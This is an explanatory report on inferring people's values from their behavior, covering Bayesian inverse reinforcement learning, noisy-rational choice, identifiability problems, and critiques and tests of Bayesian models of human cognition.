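# Inferring human values when people are only approximately Bayesian reasoners

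## How behavior is turned into estimates of what people value

Inferring human values from behavior means working backwards from what a person does to what that person wants. Economists do this to predict how households will respond to an untried tax. Machine-learning researchers do it to give robots goals that nobody knows how to write down. Cognitive scientists study how people routinely work out what someone wants by watching what they do.

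Estimating what people value from their behavior requires a theory of how wants turn into actions. In the usual theory, people hold beliefs about the world, revise them by the rules of probability when they get new evidence, and choose better options more often than worse ones. Psychologists disagree about how well this describes real people. Where it fails, an observer who relies on it can mistake a slip or a false belief for a preference.

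Estimating people's values is more trouble than extrapolating from their recorded behavior, but it is worth it because values carry over to situations in which nobody has watched the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had hardly varied, so there was little past experience to extrapolate from. Economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted from cars under the existing tax, then computed how the same drivers would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut CO2 pollution. On a much larger scale, researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off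 traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A drawback of inferring values from behavior, rather than only copying the behavior, is that the observer must assume the behavior makes sense.

### Rewards, policies and the map between them

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or outcome, and it represents what a person values. A policy describes what the person does, or how likely each action is, in every situation. The behavior model, called a planner in some papers, is the assumed map from the reward function to the policy. It predicts what a person will probably do from what they value. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call the map from values to behavior the forward model and the map from behavior to values the inverse model.

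Take a person who works near two lunch places, A and B, and eats at A on 80% of working days. The 80/20 split is the policy. The reward function is a pair of numbers, one for lunch at A and one for lunch at B, and the observer, who has only a record of lunches, wants to know them. Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a good policy.) The Bayesian version of it rests on one line:

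P(reward | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the observer found a given reward function before seeing any behavior. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behavior if the person had that reward function. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate and rescales the results to add up to 1, a step that the sign ∝ ("proportional to") leaves out. The result is the posterior, the observer's revised view of how plausible each reward function is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) set the problem up this way. Later work such as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same goal and mostly looks for better ways to do the computation.

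The likelihood must come from the behavior model, not the record of lunches, so every assumption about how people think enters the inference through the likelihood.

### Choice with noise in it

The simplest model of behavior assumes that a person always does what is best. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) makes this assumption about the behavior it observes. However, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. The assumption also leaves no room for mistakes. An optimal person who prefers restaurant A to restaurant B eats at A every day. If the person eats at B once, the observer has to conclude that B is at least as good as A, and if the person eats at both, that the two are exactly equally good.

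The usual repair is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options the model reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (value(A) − value(B))))

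which is the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers apply to people's ratings when they train language models. Turned around, it gives the observer a recipe: the logarithm of the odds equals β times the gap in value. The person in the example chooses A at odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. So the reward gap between A and B is 1.39 if β = 1, and 0.69 if β = 2.

The prior also affects the estimate when the record is finite. Suppose the observer fixes β at 1, sees ten lunches of which eight are at A, and starts with equal credence in three possibilities: a gap of 1.39 in favor of A, no gap, and a gap of 1.39 in favor of B. Treating the days as independent, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the ten choices under each possibility and ends up 87% confident in a preference for A, 13% confident in indifference, and about 0.02% confident in a preference for B. An observer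 who began 80% sure of indifference, with the rest split evenly, would still rate indifference slightly more likely than not, at 54%. After a hundred lunches in the same proportion, this difference in priors makes almost no difference to the conclusion, because the record is more than 200 million times as probable under a preference for A as under indifference.

However, observing more lunches cannot distinguish a gap of 1.39 with β = 1 from a gap of 0.69 with β = 2, because both predict a choice probability of 80%.

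### Slips or hidden reasons

Why does the person go to B one day in five? Economists and machine-learning researchers use the same formula and give different answers.

In the economic version, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by McFadden in 1973 and by Rust in 1987, the person always picks the best option. The reward from a lunch has a part that the observer can model and a part that only the person sees, such as a headache or a colleague who has asked to come along. If the hidden parts vary independently and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right), the noisy-rational formula gives the exact probability that A is the best option. A low β then means that the hidden parts are large.

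Machine-learning researchers attribute the randomness to the person choosing. They often model a person who receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which Rawat and Rust find puzzling as a description of what anyone wants. A looser interpretation is that people make mistakes, so β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and the lunches at B are mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the hidden-factor model and the unpredictability-bonus model produce the same choice probabilities when their scales match, so they cannot be distinguished from behavior alone.

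The record and the fitted numbers are the same whether the days at B were slips or had hidden reasons, but the difference matters once somebody acts on the estimate. Suppose lunch at B is worth 0 and lunch at A is worth 1.39, with β = 1, and an assistant takes over the ordering and always picks A. If the days at B were slips, the person choosing alone averages 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, and the assistant makes them better off by raising that to 1.39. If the days at B had hidden reasons, the person choosing alone averages ln(4 + 1) = 1.61 with those reasons counted in, and the assistant makes them worse off by lowering that to 1.39.

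The two traditions have borrowed from each other for some time. *The Child as Econometrician* (2014) used a choice model from econometrics to describe how children work out what other people like, and the model's predictions were consistent with children's judgments across a range of experiments.

### What stays undetermined even when the model is right

Grant that the noisy-rational model is true of the person. The observer still cannot pin the reward function down completely.

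Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to the reward of both lunches doesn't change the choice probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change them either. The observer can therefore set the zero point and unit by convention, as long as nobody compares different people's numbers as if their units matched.

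Tasks with several steps bring a less obvious ambiguity. For a single lunch the value of an option is just its reward. In a longer task it is the immediate reward plus the rewards that the action makes possible later, with later ones discounted, and behavior reveals only which totals are larger. One can therefore move reward between steps without changing what the person does. In symbols, the reward function r and the altered function

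r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

lead to the same policy. Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, E an average over what might follow, γ the discount factor, and Φ any function of the situation whatever. Researchers call the change potential-based shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the proof that, for known dynamics and a known discount factor, nothing else remains ambiguous in the noisy-rational model.

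In the walk to lunch, suppose we add a bonus of 10, suitably discounted, for setting out to the street corner, and subtract 10 when the person leaves the corner. The two cancel along any route through the corner, so the walk looks the same. If roadworks then turn people back to the office door, the person still gets the bonus for setting out but never reaches the corner, so the 10 is never subtracted. A planner that maximizes the altered reward would set out again and again to collect the bonus. The shaping ambiguity is therefore harmless for describing behavior in the world where it was observed, but it can be serious in a changed world, where the inferred values were supposed to be useful.

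Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the reward for each choice is the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward fits the behavior perfectly, but it only restates the observed probabilities on a different scale.

Econometricians usually settle the matter by assuming the value of one reward in every situation. Kang regards this assumption as a normalization, which rules out no preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value can leave the fit perfect and still spoil predictions about a new environment. Their warning matters more than Kang's point when the inferred values will be used in a new environment.

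### Bayes' rule in two places

So far only the observer has used Bayes' rule, but the person being observed can be modeled as using it too. *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who looks out of the window in summer, sees gray clouds and considers three explanations: a sunny day, rain, or a forest fire nearby. Sunny days are common but seldom gray, and forest fires would fit the view but are rare. Rain is fairly common and fits the view well, so it is the most probable explanation. A Bayesian model of cognition describes much of human thought and perception as combining prior beliefs with evidence, then choosing the response with the lowest expected loss. If B is a longer walk than A, the person's belief about the clouds will affect the recorded lunch choices.

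*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) separates the subject's inference about the world from the experimenter's inference about the subject. A perceptual model describes how the subject forms beliefs from sensory input, and a response model describes how those beliefs and the subject's preferences lead to action. The experimenter then uses Bayes' rule to infer the subject's beliefs and preferences from observed behavior.

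The observer's inference about a person is easily confused with the person's own inference about the world. An observer can correctly use Bayes' rule to study someone who reasons terribly, provided that the behavior model describes the terrible reasoning. The dispute over Bayesian accounts of the mind concerns the person's inference. If the critics are right, the inference formula above still holds, but the observer needs a different likelihood.

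The two inferences meet in inverse planning, the name cognitive scientists give to inferring goals by running a model of planning backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, offered it as an account of how people read one another. In their model an agent pays a small cost for each step until it reaches its goal, and it chooses its steps by the noisy-rational formula. An onlooker works out how probable the observed path would be under each possible goal and then applies

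P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

To test this, the researchers showed 16 people animations of a circle moving through a simple maze towards one of three lettered goals, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. At set moments the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their judgments were much like the model's. For instance, when the circle went around a wall that had a gap, they rated it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap.

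Baker and colleagues compared several versions of their inverse planning model. The version that allowed the circle to change its goal on the way correlated at 0.97 with participants' ratings, against 0.82 for one that allowed only a single fixed goal. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards, reached 0.96. Inverse planning did only slightly better than this rule, but the difference came from trials designed to separate the two. In those trials the latest steps were ambiguous while the whole path was not, and participants did use the whole path. The margin was wider, 0.95 against 0.91, when a second group judged earlier moments with hindsight. The experimenters drew the paths and the circles had no goals of their own, so the results are evidence about how people attribute goals to others, and hardly at all about whether those attributions are correct.

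The fitted values of β are perhaps more instructive than the correlations. For the same circles on the same paths, the single-goal model matched the ratings best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2.0. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise, so it has to treat the agent as unreliable. β therefore partly measures what the observer has left out. Somebody who goes to B every Friday to meet a friend will look careless to an observer whose candidate reward functions ignore the day of the week.

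The agent in the 2009 model sees the whole maze, so its beliefs are true. Later, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, jointly inferred the beliefs and desires of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, also inferred what the agent has perceived. In these models, the observer applies Bayes' rule to a person who is also forming beliefs from evidence, so a mistaken account of how the person forms beliefs can lead to mistaken conclusions about what the person wants.

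### Four ways to arrive at 80%

The record of lunches gives one number, the share of days the person went to A. Explaining that number may involve two rewards, a value of β, a set of beliefs, and an account of how much the person thinks before setting off. Many combinations of these will fit, and they imply very different things about the person's values.

The plainest explanation is taste: the person likes A better, by 1.39 if β = 1.

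Alternatively, the person may have a false belief. Suppose the food at B is worth 1 more to them than the food at A, a long wait would lower the value of a visit by 4, and they think there is a 60% chance of a long wait at B. The expected advantage of A is then 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4, and the person goes to A 80% of the time. If B hired more staff last month and no longer has long waits, an observer who attributes these choices to taste will wrongly conclude that the person prefers the food at A.

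The effort of checking a menu can produce the same split. Suppose B's menu changes daily and is better than A's on half of all days. The person checks it two days in five, goes wherever the food is better on those days, and otherwise goes to A without looking. They end up at A 80% of the time, even though they would divide their lunches evenly if B's menu were posted at the office door.

Finally, Ho and Griffiths list habit among the mental states that cognitive scientists have added to inverse planning. A person who walks to A out of habit three days in five, and has no preference on the other days and is equally likely to go either way, ends up at A 80% of the time even though the reward gap is zero.

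## What critics of Bayesian models of the mind have shown

If someone eats lunch at A on 80% of days, an observer could explain it by taste, false belief, a menu check or habit. The same four explanations would be available if the figure were 60% or 95%. Critics of Bayesian models of the mind object to this kind of flexibility. In four critiques published between 2011 and 2013, they argued that researchers choose the parts of a model after seeing the data and favor tasks and model versions that happen to fit, and that simpler non-Bayesian models often predict behavior just as well.

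### Priors and utilities chosen to fit

Jones and Love began the exchange in 2011. According to *The Bayesian boom* (Hahn, 2014), they complained that most Bayesian models are poorly constrained because the modelers measure neither the environment nor the mental process. Jones and Love did not want to abolish the models. Their reply to commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), contrasted a "Bayesian Fundamentalism" that neglects psychological mechanism with a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that takes account of it.

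Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), supplied case studies. One concerns an illusion: objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it in 2002 with a prior that most things move slowly. Poor contrast makes the evidence from the eyes less reliable, so the prior counts for more. If the prior is a bell curve centered on zero and the measurement noise is a bell curve too, then

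perceived speed = measured speed × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the prior and N the variance of the noise. Suppose V is 4 and the measured speed is 10. In clear air, with N at 1, the object seems to move at 8. In fog, with N at 4, it seems to move at 5.

Weiss and colleagues wrote that they had "no direct evidence" for the slow prior. They also added a function relating actual to perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis say its only justification was that it improved the fit. Other experimenters later found that fast objects often look faster at low contrast. The formula above cannot produce that result, because V / (V + N) is never more than 1. Stocker and Simoncelli, who had developed a similar model, noted that a prior that rises again at high speeds could fit such data. Bowers and Davis object that the only evidence for this new prior is the result it would have to explain.

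The critics' penalty kick example is effectively a case of value inference. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump before they know. In 2009, Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie explained this by changing the assumption about what goalkeepers want. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal while standing still than while diving. If the utility function (called a reward function in this report) includes this feeling, jumping early is optimal.

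Suppose, using invented numbers, that jumping early saves 20% of kicks and waiting saves 30%. A goal conceded after a jump counts as a loss of 1, and a goal conceded while waiting counts as a loss of 1 + e, where e is the added embarrassment. The expected loss is 0.8 from jumping and 0.7 × (1 + e) from waiting, so jumping is better whenever e is more than one seventh. A modeler can therefore call goalkeepers optimal whether they jump or wait, by concluding that e is above one seventh if they jump and below it if they wait. Bowers and Davis find the embarrassment explanation plausible, but they object that the goalkeepers could have been called optimal whatever they did. Asking goalkeepers how they feel after each kind of goal would be a better test, because their answers could contradict the model.

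The same modelers sometimes need opposite assumptions for similar tasks. In Wason's card task, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and say which ones they would turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Logic requires the A and the 7, but people often choose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is close to optimal if people want the most informative cards and assume that As and 2s are rare. But in 65 experiments pooled by Schroyens and Schaeken, where people judged whether a conclusion follows from an if-then statement, their model fits only if they assume the same kinds of items are common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the other. That may be true, but they reached this explanation by thinking about the data rather than deriving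 it from Bayes' rule.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), replied that Bowers and Davis had confused models with a framework. Experiments can refute a model because it makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and scientists keep or drop it depending on whether those models are productive. Nobody can refute the Bayesian framework directly, but the same is true of the germ theory of disease. Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than others, since people who build neural networks choose an architecture, a learning rule and a training set, even though those choices are harder to see.

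Hahn distinguishes flexible models from vague ones. A flexible model's predictions change with its settings, but each setting gives a definite prediction that can fail. For instance, Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories has one important free parameter, which controls how readily a new category forms. Researchers have compared the model with rivals across values of that parameter, and some rivals did better. Other Bayesian models have no free parameters. Harris and Hahn, for example, asked people to use the testimony of unreliable witnesses to judge where a body was likely to be, and the task itself fixed the prior probabilities.

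I think this refutes the claim that Bayesian models as such are unfalsifiable, but it doesn't help much with the goalkeepers. In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis said that they had never accused Bayesian models of having more free parts than others, and had only disputed the claim that Bayesian models have fewer. More importantly for value inference, they also argued that when one set of priors and likelihoods fits the data, another may well fit equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the set the modeler chose.

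In 2017, Tauber and colleagues offered a different response, distinguishing Bayesian models that set a standard of optimal behavior from those that only describe what a person believes and how those beliefs change. A modeler using the descriptive kind can drop the claim of optimality and estimate the person's actual prior, however badly it matches the world. This removes the temptation to adjust the prior to make behavior look optimal. But the prior must then also be estimated from behavior, and changing it can often have the same effect on predicted behavior as changing the losses.

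### Tasks and models that happen to work

A model with fixed parts can still look better than it is if researchers mostly report the tasks on which it succeeds. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, examined a study by Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum in which people judged whether towers of blocks on a screen would fall. A model that combined Newtonian physics with slightly blurred perception closely matched people's answers. Hamrick and her colleagues concluded that people apply Newtonian principles generally, but cautioned that the work was preliminary.

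Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which depends on the same physics of weight, distance and leverage. For a wide range of arrangements and any reasonable amount of perceptual blur, the model predicted that people would always get the answer right. But children and many untutored adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot. Marcus and Davis list similar pairs of findings in word learning, memory, social judgment and other areas, where people perform near-optimally on one task and poorly on a related one.

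They also showed that whether people's answers count as optimal can depend on an assumption that looks like a technicality. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had asked people to predict a film's total earnings after hearing that it had taken in $10 million so far. The prior came from records of real films, and Griffiths and colleagues later cited the study as one with properly constrained assumptions. However, the model assumed that a person is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took in $158 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had made $10 million. A film that is now playing has usually earned most of what it ever will, and on that assumption the people in the study guessed too high, though their answers were optimal under the original one.

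The choice of decision rule matters even more here, because value inference also uses one. Frank and Goodman studied how people use a single word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so "circle" is twice as specific. In their model, speakers choose words in proportion to specificity, so someone who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time. People's answers came to 67%. Marcus and Davis point out that under standard decision theory the speaker would choose the best word every time, so the figure would be 100%. They also suspect that the wording of the question produced the split, because participants had to divide $100 between the words instead of saying one.

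Frank and Goodman's rule is the noisy-rational model with the logarithm of specificity as the value and β set to 1. The rule Marcus and Davis prefer is the same model with β approaching infinity. An observer who uses the noisy-rational model to infer values therefore faces the same objection, unless something other than its fit to the data supports the chosen β.

Eberhardt and Danks made a more general version of this argument in 2011. If a person thinks that one answer has a 70% chance of being right, and wants to be right, the rational choice is to give that answer every time. Yet researchers often treat a Bayesian model as supported when 70% of a group give that answer and the rest are spread over the alternatives. This pattern, called probability matching, supports the model only with further assumptions about how people turn beliefs into answers. Researchers could test those assumptions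 but usually had not. Eberhardt and Danks argue that weakening the notion of rationality to permit matching doesn't help much, because models that aren't Bayesian would then also qualify as rational.

In 2015, Goodman and colleagues replied that Marcus and Davis's points were useful to consider but did not reveal a systematic problem with probabilistic modeling. Researchers in some areas have been more careful than those in the critics' examples. Holyoak and Lu (2011), in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition*, describe how work on causal learning advanced largely because researchers formulated several Bayesian models and systematically compared them with data. Such comparisons are a good answer to the worry that researchers pick a convenient version of a model, but a weaker answer to the balance beam example, in which success on one task did not carry over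 to a very similar one.

*Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on Jones and Love, treats this habit among Bayesians as part of a wider tendency to call human judgments rational once the data are in. It names this tendency "Rationalist Fundamentalism".

### Simpler rivals

The study of everyday predictions also shows how a much cruder model can match a Bayesian one. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict the life span of a man who is now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. Their model combined the real distribution of life spans with the man's current age and predicted the median of the resulting distribution. People's predictions often matched the model's, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people were not using rules of thumb that ignore prior probabilities.

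Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then built a model that bases each prediction on just two remembered cases, and it fit the data equally well. They wanted to show that the data could not support so strong a conclusion, not to offer a realistic theory of the mind. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than the two-memory model, but Bowers and Davis want comparisons with more plausible rivals. For example, people might know that life expectancy is about 75, give roughly that answer for anyone younger, and add a few years for a man already past it.

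Griffiths and colleagues say the charge that Bayesians don't compare their models with others is largely false. They cite several articles that do, including one that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian alternatives. Bowers and Davis reply that they wrote "rarely", not "never", and that the alternatives are often straw men. Counting articles would settle how often Bayesians make such comparisons. It is harder to settle whether a rule of thumb and a Bayesian model are competing explanations at all, which the two sides also dispute.

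### What a Bayesian model is a model of

The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study a mind. The computational level concerns the problem the mind has to solve, the algorithmic level concerns the steps it uses to solve it, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) gives the example of hearing a word. The problem is to recognize the word, the algorithm weighs and combines features of the sound, and circuits in the auditory cortex carry out those steps.

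Griffiths and colleagues place most Bayesian models at the computational level and compare them to aerodynamics, which explains why wings have to work as they do without describing bones or muscles. On this view, a physicist's and a biologist's accounts of bird flight can both be correct, and it would be odd to reject one because the other fits better. A process can also approximate Bayesian inference without looking Bayesian. For example, a person might store past events and recall those that resemble the present case. The stored events then act like draws from a prior and the similarity acts like a likelihood, although the person never multiplies probabilities. Even the two memories in Mozer's account could be treated as a very small sample from the prior.

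Bowers and Davis doubt that Bayesians have been this modest. They quote Tenenbaum, Kemp, Griffiths and Goodman, who wrote in 2011 of "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels", and note that Weiss and colleagues titled their article on the speed illusion "Motion illusions as optimal percepts". They also question what a Bayesian model adds if it only states the ideal solution, since any reasonably good way of solving a problem will produce similar behavior. They would be more impressed by a new prediction that existing non-Bayesian models miss.

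Retreating to the computational level protects Bayesian models from one kind of refutation, but makes them less informative about what a person believes or wants. An aerodynamic model can correctly describe flight without any of its terms referring to a part of the bird. Similarly, a Bayesian model can correctly describe behavior even if neither its prior nor its utilities correspond to anything in the person's mind.

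### Testing whether the mind applies Bayes' rule

Xue and Rahnev propose testing the algorithmic claim separately. Their explicit-Bayes hypothesis holds that the mind's algorithms apply Bayes' rule, even if the priors or assumed rewards are wrong. For a given task, researchers fit models that apply the rule and models that don't, and the hypothesis gains or loses support depending on which kind fits better. If both kinds make the same predictions, researchers need more data. Xue and Rahnev suggest simple tasks under many conditions, such as judging the tilt of a striped patch under all 64 combinations of four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast.

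Critics' main evidence so far comes from studies of confidence. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, asked what people report when they say how sure they are. The Bayesian account is that they report the probability that they are right, while the rival account is that they report how strong the sensory evidence feels, without converting it into a probability.

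The two accounts differ when the difficulty of the task changes. Suppose a patch tilts left or right, and each tilt produces evidence x that follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. Let d be the distance between the centers of the two curves, which is larger when the task is easier, and let x = 0 be the midpoint. If both tilts are equally common, then

log odds of "right" = d × x

A person who reports high confidence whenever the evidence x passes 1 is using odds of 1.6 to 1 in a hard condition (d = 0.5), 2.7 to 1 in a medium one (d = 1) and 7.4 to 1 in an easy one (d = 2). A person who always requires odds of 2.7 to 1 must move the threshold on x from 2 in the hard condition to 1 in the medium one and 0.5 in the easy one. Researchers can therefore test whether people keep the threshold or the odds constant across conditions.

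Xue and colleagues analyzed three experiments with 20 people each. In an older data set, each person had judged 2,800 patches at three levels of contrast. In a new experiment with 750 trials per person, participants saw a cue indicating the difficulty before each patch. In another, with 720 trials per person, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time and participants received feedback after each trial, which should have made the Bayesian calculation as easy as possible. They scored how far each threshold moved between the hard and easy conditions, with 0 meaning no movement.

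| Experiment | Movement on the evidence scale | Movement on the log-odds scale | Average lead of the raw-evidence models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty visible but not announced | 0.09 | 0.44 | 2,122 |
| Difficulty announced before each patch | 0.17 | 0.46 | 591 |
| Difficulty fixed for 120 trials, with feedback | 0.19 | 0.51 | 361 |

The last column comes from fitting eight pairs of models. The two models in each pair shared assumptions about matters such as lapses of attention, and differed only in whether confidence followed probability or raw evidence. The lead is the difference, summed over participants, in the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. The raw-evidence model fit better in every pair in all three experiments. In the older data set, the best raw-evidence model also fit each of the 20 people better than the best Bayesian model did.

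People became more Bayesian with practice. In the first half of the experiment with feedback, the thresholds moved by 0.24 on the evidence scale and 0.77 on the log-odds scale. In the second half, they moved by a nearly equal 0.47 and 0.52. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who are new to a task than about people with long training in it.

The hypothesis that Xue and Rahnev proposed in 2026 also differs from the account that Xue and colleagues tested in 2024. The earlier account assumes that people know how the task works and correctly estimate their probability of being right. The later explicit-Bayes hypothesis allows errors in the quantities people put into Bayes' rule, so a person who applied the rule with mistaken ideas about the task's difficulty could fail the 2024 test and still fit the 2026 hypothesis. Xue and colleagues consider extra assumptions that would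 reconcile their results with the Bayesian account, such as that people dislike giving high ratings in easy conditions by just enough to keep their thresholds constant. They find this unlikely but acknowledge that their results cannot settle which assumption fails, and Xue and Rahnev call the evidence preliminary.

The title of a conference poster by Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, states a result that would also be awkward for the Bayesian account, since Bayes' rule combines evidence with prior information.

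Xue and Rahnev say that even repeated failures of the explicit-Bayes hypothesis would not refute Bayesian models at the computational level. Such failures would, however, change how those models should be interpreted. Some Bayesians seem open to this view. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026), for example, titled their paper *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*.

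### Predicting a person and describing one

The balance beam is the critics' most worrying example for anyone who only wants to forecast behavior. It shows that a model can fit one task closely and fail on another that looks almost the same, so an observer who has fitted a model to people's lunch choices has little reason to trust its predictions about their pension choices. Choosing priors and utilities after seeing the data also threatens forecasts, because a flexible enough model can fit chance patterns. New data can expose this problem if the modeler fixes the priors and utilities in advance.

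The success of simpler models and the confidence experiments both cast doubt on whether a Bayesian model's fitted prior is what the person believes and its fitted utility is what the person wants. Simpler models' success doesn't undermine forecasts, because if a two-memory rule and a Bayesian model predict the same answers, a forecaster can use either. The confidence experiments mostly don't undermine them either, since one can predict people's ratings well by adopting the model that fits them.

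Value inference depends on reading the fitted utilities as the person's real preferences. Suppose a model with an embarrassment term predicts a goalkeeper's jumps perfectly. The goalkeeper may dread looking idle, may wrongly believe that jumping early saves more goals, or may jump out of habit after years of coaching. An assistant that took the fitted utilities at face value would help the goalkeeper look busy, which would be helpful in the first case but harmful in the other two. More footage of the same jumps would not separate these cases. Showing the goalkeeper the statistics on saves might, because they should correct a false belief but not remove a dread of looking idle.

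Models that include the limits of human thinking may describe the person better, although they also have adjustable parts. A good forecast gives weaker support to a claim about welfare than it seems to. For example, economists can use Danish drivers' later purchases to test a prediction of how the drivers will respond to a new car tax. But the claim that the drivers will be better off also assumes that the fitted utilities are the drivers' own, which the purchases alone cannot test.

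## Telling beliefs apart from goals

The verbal dispute over just-so stories left open the mathematical question of whether two different sets of beliefs and goals can fit the same behavior equally well. The answer depends on the kind of data available. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. A person's beliefs and goals are sometimes identifiable from their choices under several suitably different conditions, but not from the same choice repeated any number of times.

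### How beliefs and goals trade off

Take the two restaurants again, with new numbers. Lunch at A is worth 2. B sometimes serves a dish that is worth R to the person, and on other days lunch there is worth nothing to them. The person has to choose before seeing the menu, and believes that the dish is on with probability q. If β = 1, the person goes to A on 80% of days when

2 − qR = ln 4 = 1.39, so qR = 0.61

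The lunches determine only the product of the dish's value to the person and the chance they give it, which is about 0.61. A person who values the dish at 2 and gives it about a 31% chance behaves the same as a person who values it at 4 and gives it about a 15% chance. A longer record would make the estimate of the product more precise, but it would not distinguish between these two people.

The two values of R lead to different predictions once somebody acts on the estimate. Suppose an assistant phones restaurant B and tells the person that the dish is on today. The person is then indifferent between the restaurants if R = 2, but goes to B 88% of the time if R = 4. If R is actually 4, an assistant that assumed R = 2 would have badly underestimated the value of the phone call.

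The belief q can be split further, into a prior and a likelihood. Suppose the 31% is the person's belief after smelling something promising from the street. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the smell are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the smell is when the dish is on. A person who started at 10% and thinks the smell is four times as probable on those days ends up at 31%. So does a person who started at 18% and thinks it is twice as probable. Different combinations of prior, likelihood and reward can therefore explain the same behavior.

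Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar gave the general version in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014). A Bayesian who has received evidence x picks the response a with the lowest total of

prior(s) × likelihood(x given s) × loss(a, s)

over all the states s that the world might be in. Now multiply the prior by some function φ₁(s), the likelihood by φ₂(s) and the loss by φ₃(s), and choose the three functions so that their product is the same constant in every state. Every total then changes by the same factor, so the response with the lowest total stays the same. For example, a modeler can double the prior weight on rain and halve the cost of every mistake made when it rains, and the model will predict the same behavior as before.

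### Ruling out some of the trades

The rain example works only because the modeler may set a separate loss for mistakes in each state. If a mistake of a given size must carry the same loss in every state, the modeler can't make that particular trade. Acerbi and colleagues list three sources of such constraints. A theory of how the senses work can limit the likelihood. An experimenter can pay people by a known rule and assume they adopt it as their loss function. Or the experimenter can take extra measurements in a separate experiment or under other conditions in the same one.

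Researchers simulated people whose priors they knew, then tried to recover those priors from the simulated behavior. One task was to reproduce time intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds in one condition and 847 to 1,200 milliseconds in another, with 500 trials in each. The recovered priors were poor, and usually much too narrow. The fit could not separate noise in people's sense of time from noise in their button presses, and this made the estimated priors wrong too. Running 1,000 trials in a single condition helped only slightly. Measuring the button-press noise separately mostly solved the problem.

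The other task was judging speed, where earlier researchers had inferred that people expect slow motion. The simulations recovered the prior fairly well, even without the usual assumption that people know how noisy their own vision is. This gives some support to the slow-speed prior, which Bowers and Davis criticized, because it means the experiment can reveal people's prior if they are Bayesians of roughly the assumed kind. But the simulated people were Bayesian by construction, so the simulations cannot show that real people are Bayesians of that kind.

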